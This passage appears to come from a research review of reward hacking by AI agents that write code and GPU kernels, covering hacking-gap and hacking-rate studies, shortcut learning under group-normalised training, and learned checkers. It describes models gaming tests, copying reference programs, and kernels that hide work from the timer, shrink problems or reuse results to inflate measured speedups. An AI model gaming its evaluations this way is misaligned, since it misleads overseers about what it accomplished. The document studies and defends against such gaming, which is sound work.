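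A large "reward hacking gap" is good evidence that the visible score is misleading but, despite the name, weaker evidence that the agent cheated. The real compiler from the same search has a gap of 10 points, apparently because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, has a gap of 14.5 points even though it was never optimised on the visible tests. It loses nearly all of those points because it accepts invalid C programs, and the visible tests contain only valid ones.

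Adding combined features to the visible tests helped on some tasks and not on others. It cut the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9 but widened it on the C compiler by 25 points. The database has only 11 hidden tests, worth 9 points each, so the improvement amounts to about three tests.

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues include an earlier study of agents that optimise existing code. Its *hacking rate* is the share of optimisations that improve the public score but not the private one. For GPU kernels from KernelBench, the public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The hacking rate was 73.8%. On ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation puzzles, the private score came from a larger set of test cases, and the hacking rate was 46.8%.

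The *hacking gap* in that study measures the extent of hacking as the relative improvement in the public score minus the relative improvement in the private score. The hacking rate and the hacking gap can rank models differently. On KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate of three models, at 84.0%, but the smallest average gap, at 0.70. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate, at 70.5%, and the largest gap, at 0.96.

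Cheating may not account for all of the KernelBench figure. If a kernel takes 2% of training time and an agent honestly doubles its speed, training gets only about 1% faster. Timing noise could hide that gain, and the study would then count the optimisation as a hack. Noise less easily explains why the difference between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

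### Why training reinforces a shortcut

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, also trained models to write GPU kernels. In their first attempts, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference program instead of writing a kernel. Such an answer passes the correctness check and runs at the reference's speed, so it earns about 1.3 under their scoring rule, which gives a correct kernel 0.3 plus its speedup over the reference.

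The training method explains why a weak model learns this so readily. After subtracting the group's average, it also divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and score 0, while one copy scores 1.3:

average = 1.3 / 16 = 0.081

standard deviation = 1.3 × √(1/16 × 15/16) = 0.315

advantage of the copy = (1.3 − 0.081) / 0.315 = 3.87

The reward of 1.3 cancels out, so any positive reward would give the copy the same advantage, √15. When a model can't yet write a working kernel, training reinforces only the shortcut.

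Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, but shortcuts still appeared. On tasks that ask for several operations in one kernel, the model combined only the easy ones and left the slow ones to the existing library. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's functions, which a simple rule can detect.

In the initial version of *CUDA-L1*, 82 of 250 kernels exploited the timer. They moved work to a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer didn't measure, so the measured speedup averaged 18 although the computation was no faster. Other kernels shrank the problem, reused old results or put off the work until after the timer stopped. Changing the timer to wait for all the work prevented the first exploit. Li and colleagues report an average speedup of 3.12 for the final model, with a median of 1.42.

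### Can a learned checker guard the measurement?

Li and colleagues also use a learned grader to protect the reward from execution. When a kernel's reward jumps, a second model reads the code and decides whether it exploits the measurement. The model's prompt includes the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits, which grows as new ones turn up.

A further safeguard limits each reward to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. This keeps one huge speedup from outweighing moderate ones, but it doesn't reduce the advantage of the lone shortcut in the example above, because training normalises the limited rewards within the group again. With one success and 15 equal failures, the advantage returns to 3.87.

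Models still miss many exploits. Zhao and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark of 517 recorded runs covering 54 kinds of reward hacking, on which GPT-5.2 had a detection rate of 63%. If a third of a policy's kernels cheated, as in the first version of *CUDA-L1*, a checker with that detection rate and no false alarms would leave cheating in about 15% of the kernels it let through. Training would then favour the kinds of cheating the checker misses, as it favours any grader's errors. Hidden tests are no guarantee either. In *EvilGenie*, which Zhao and colleagues also cite, language-model judges detected reward hacking better than hidden tests did.

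Asking an agent to check itself gave erratic results. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, the agent reviewed its own history for signs of hacking whenever its public score improved. The hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. When the review instead followed a random 15% of steps, the KernelBench rate was 61.5%, but at 10% and 20% it was about 80%. There is no obvious reason why 15% should work when 10% and 20% do not, so chance probably accounts for part of the effect.

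### Is execution the only evidence worth optimising?

Lee and colleagues argue that only real execution adds evidence about which program will win. Their theorem supports this when winning means getting the better result in the run. It doesn't settle what to do when that result is a proxy. Let G be whether a program does what the user wants, R its visible test result, and X the task and code. For ideal decision rules,

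E[max P(G | X, R)] ≥ E[max P(G | R)]

where each maximum is over the two possible values of G. The left side is the best accuracy available to someone who reads the code and sees the test result, and the right side is the best for someone who sees only the result. The stored-answer compiler is an extreme case. Its 97% looks excellent, while a glance at the source reveals that it compiles nothing.

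A grader can also help when the tests are sound but every attempt at a hard task fails them. The tests then give the policy nothing to learn from, but a grader can still score the closest attempt highest. This may be why adding SWE-RM's score to test results improved training. But Shum and colleagues measured that improvement with tests, so it can't show whether the grader made up for faulty tests.

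The best argument for execution is that people can fix its flaws. Once the timer waits for all the work to finish, no kernel can score better by hiding work from it, however long training lasts. A learned grader that overrates some feature of the code has no comparable fix, because new data may reduce the error without removing it.

These considerations favour letting a grader lower the reward from execution before letting it raise that reward. A checker like the one in *CUDA-L1* can only take reward away from a program that did well when run. If it misses an exploit, the policy gets the reward it would have got from execution alone. SWE-RM also scores programs that fail their tests, which makes it useful on hard tasks but gives the policy a second target to exploit. However, a checker as strict as Jin and Chen's judges would also penalise many real improvements.
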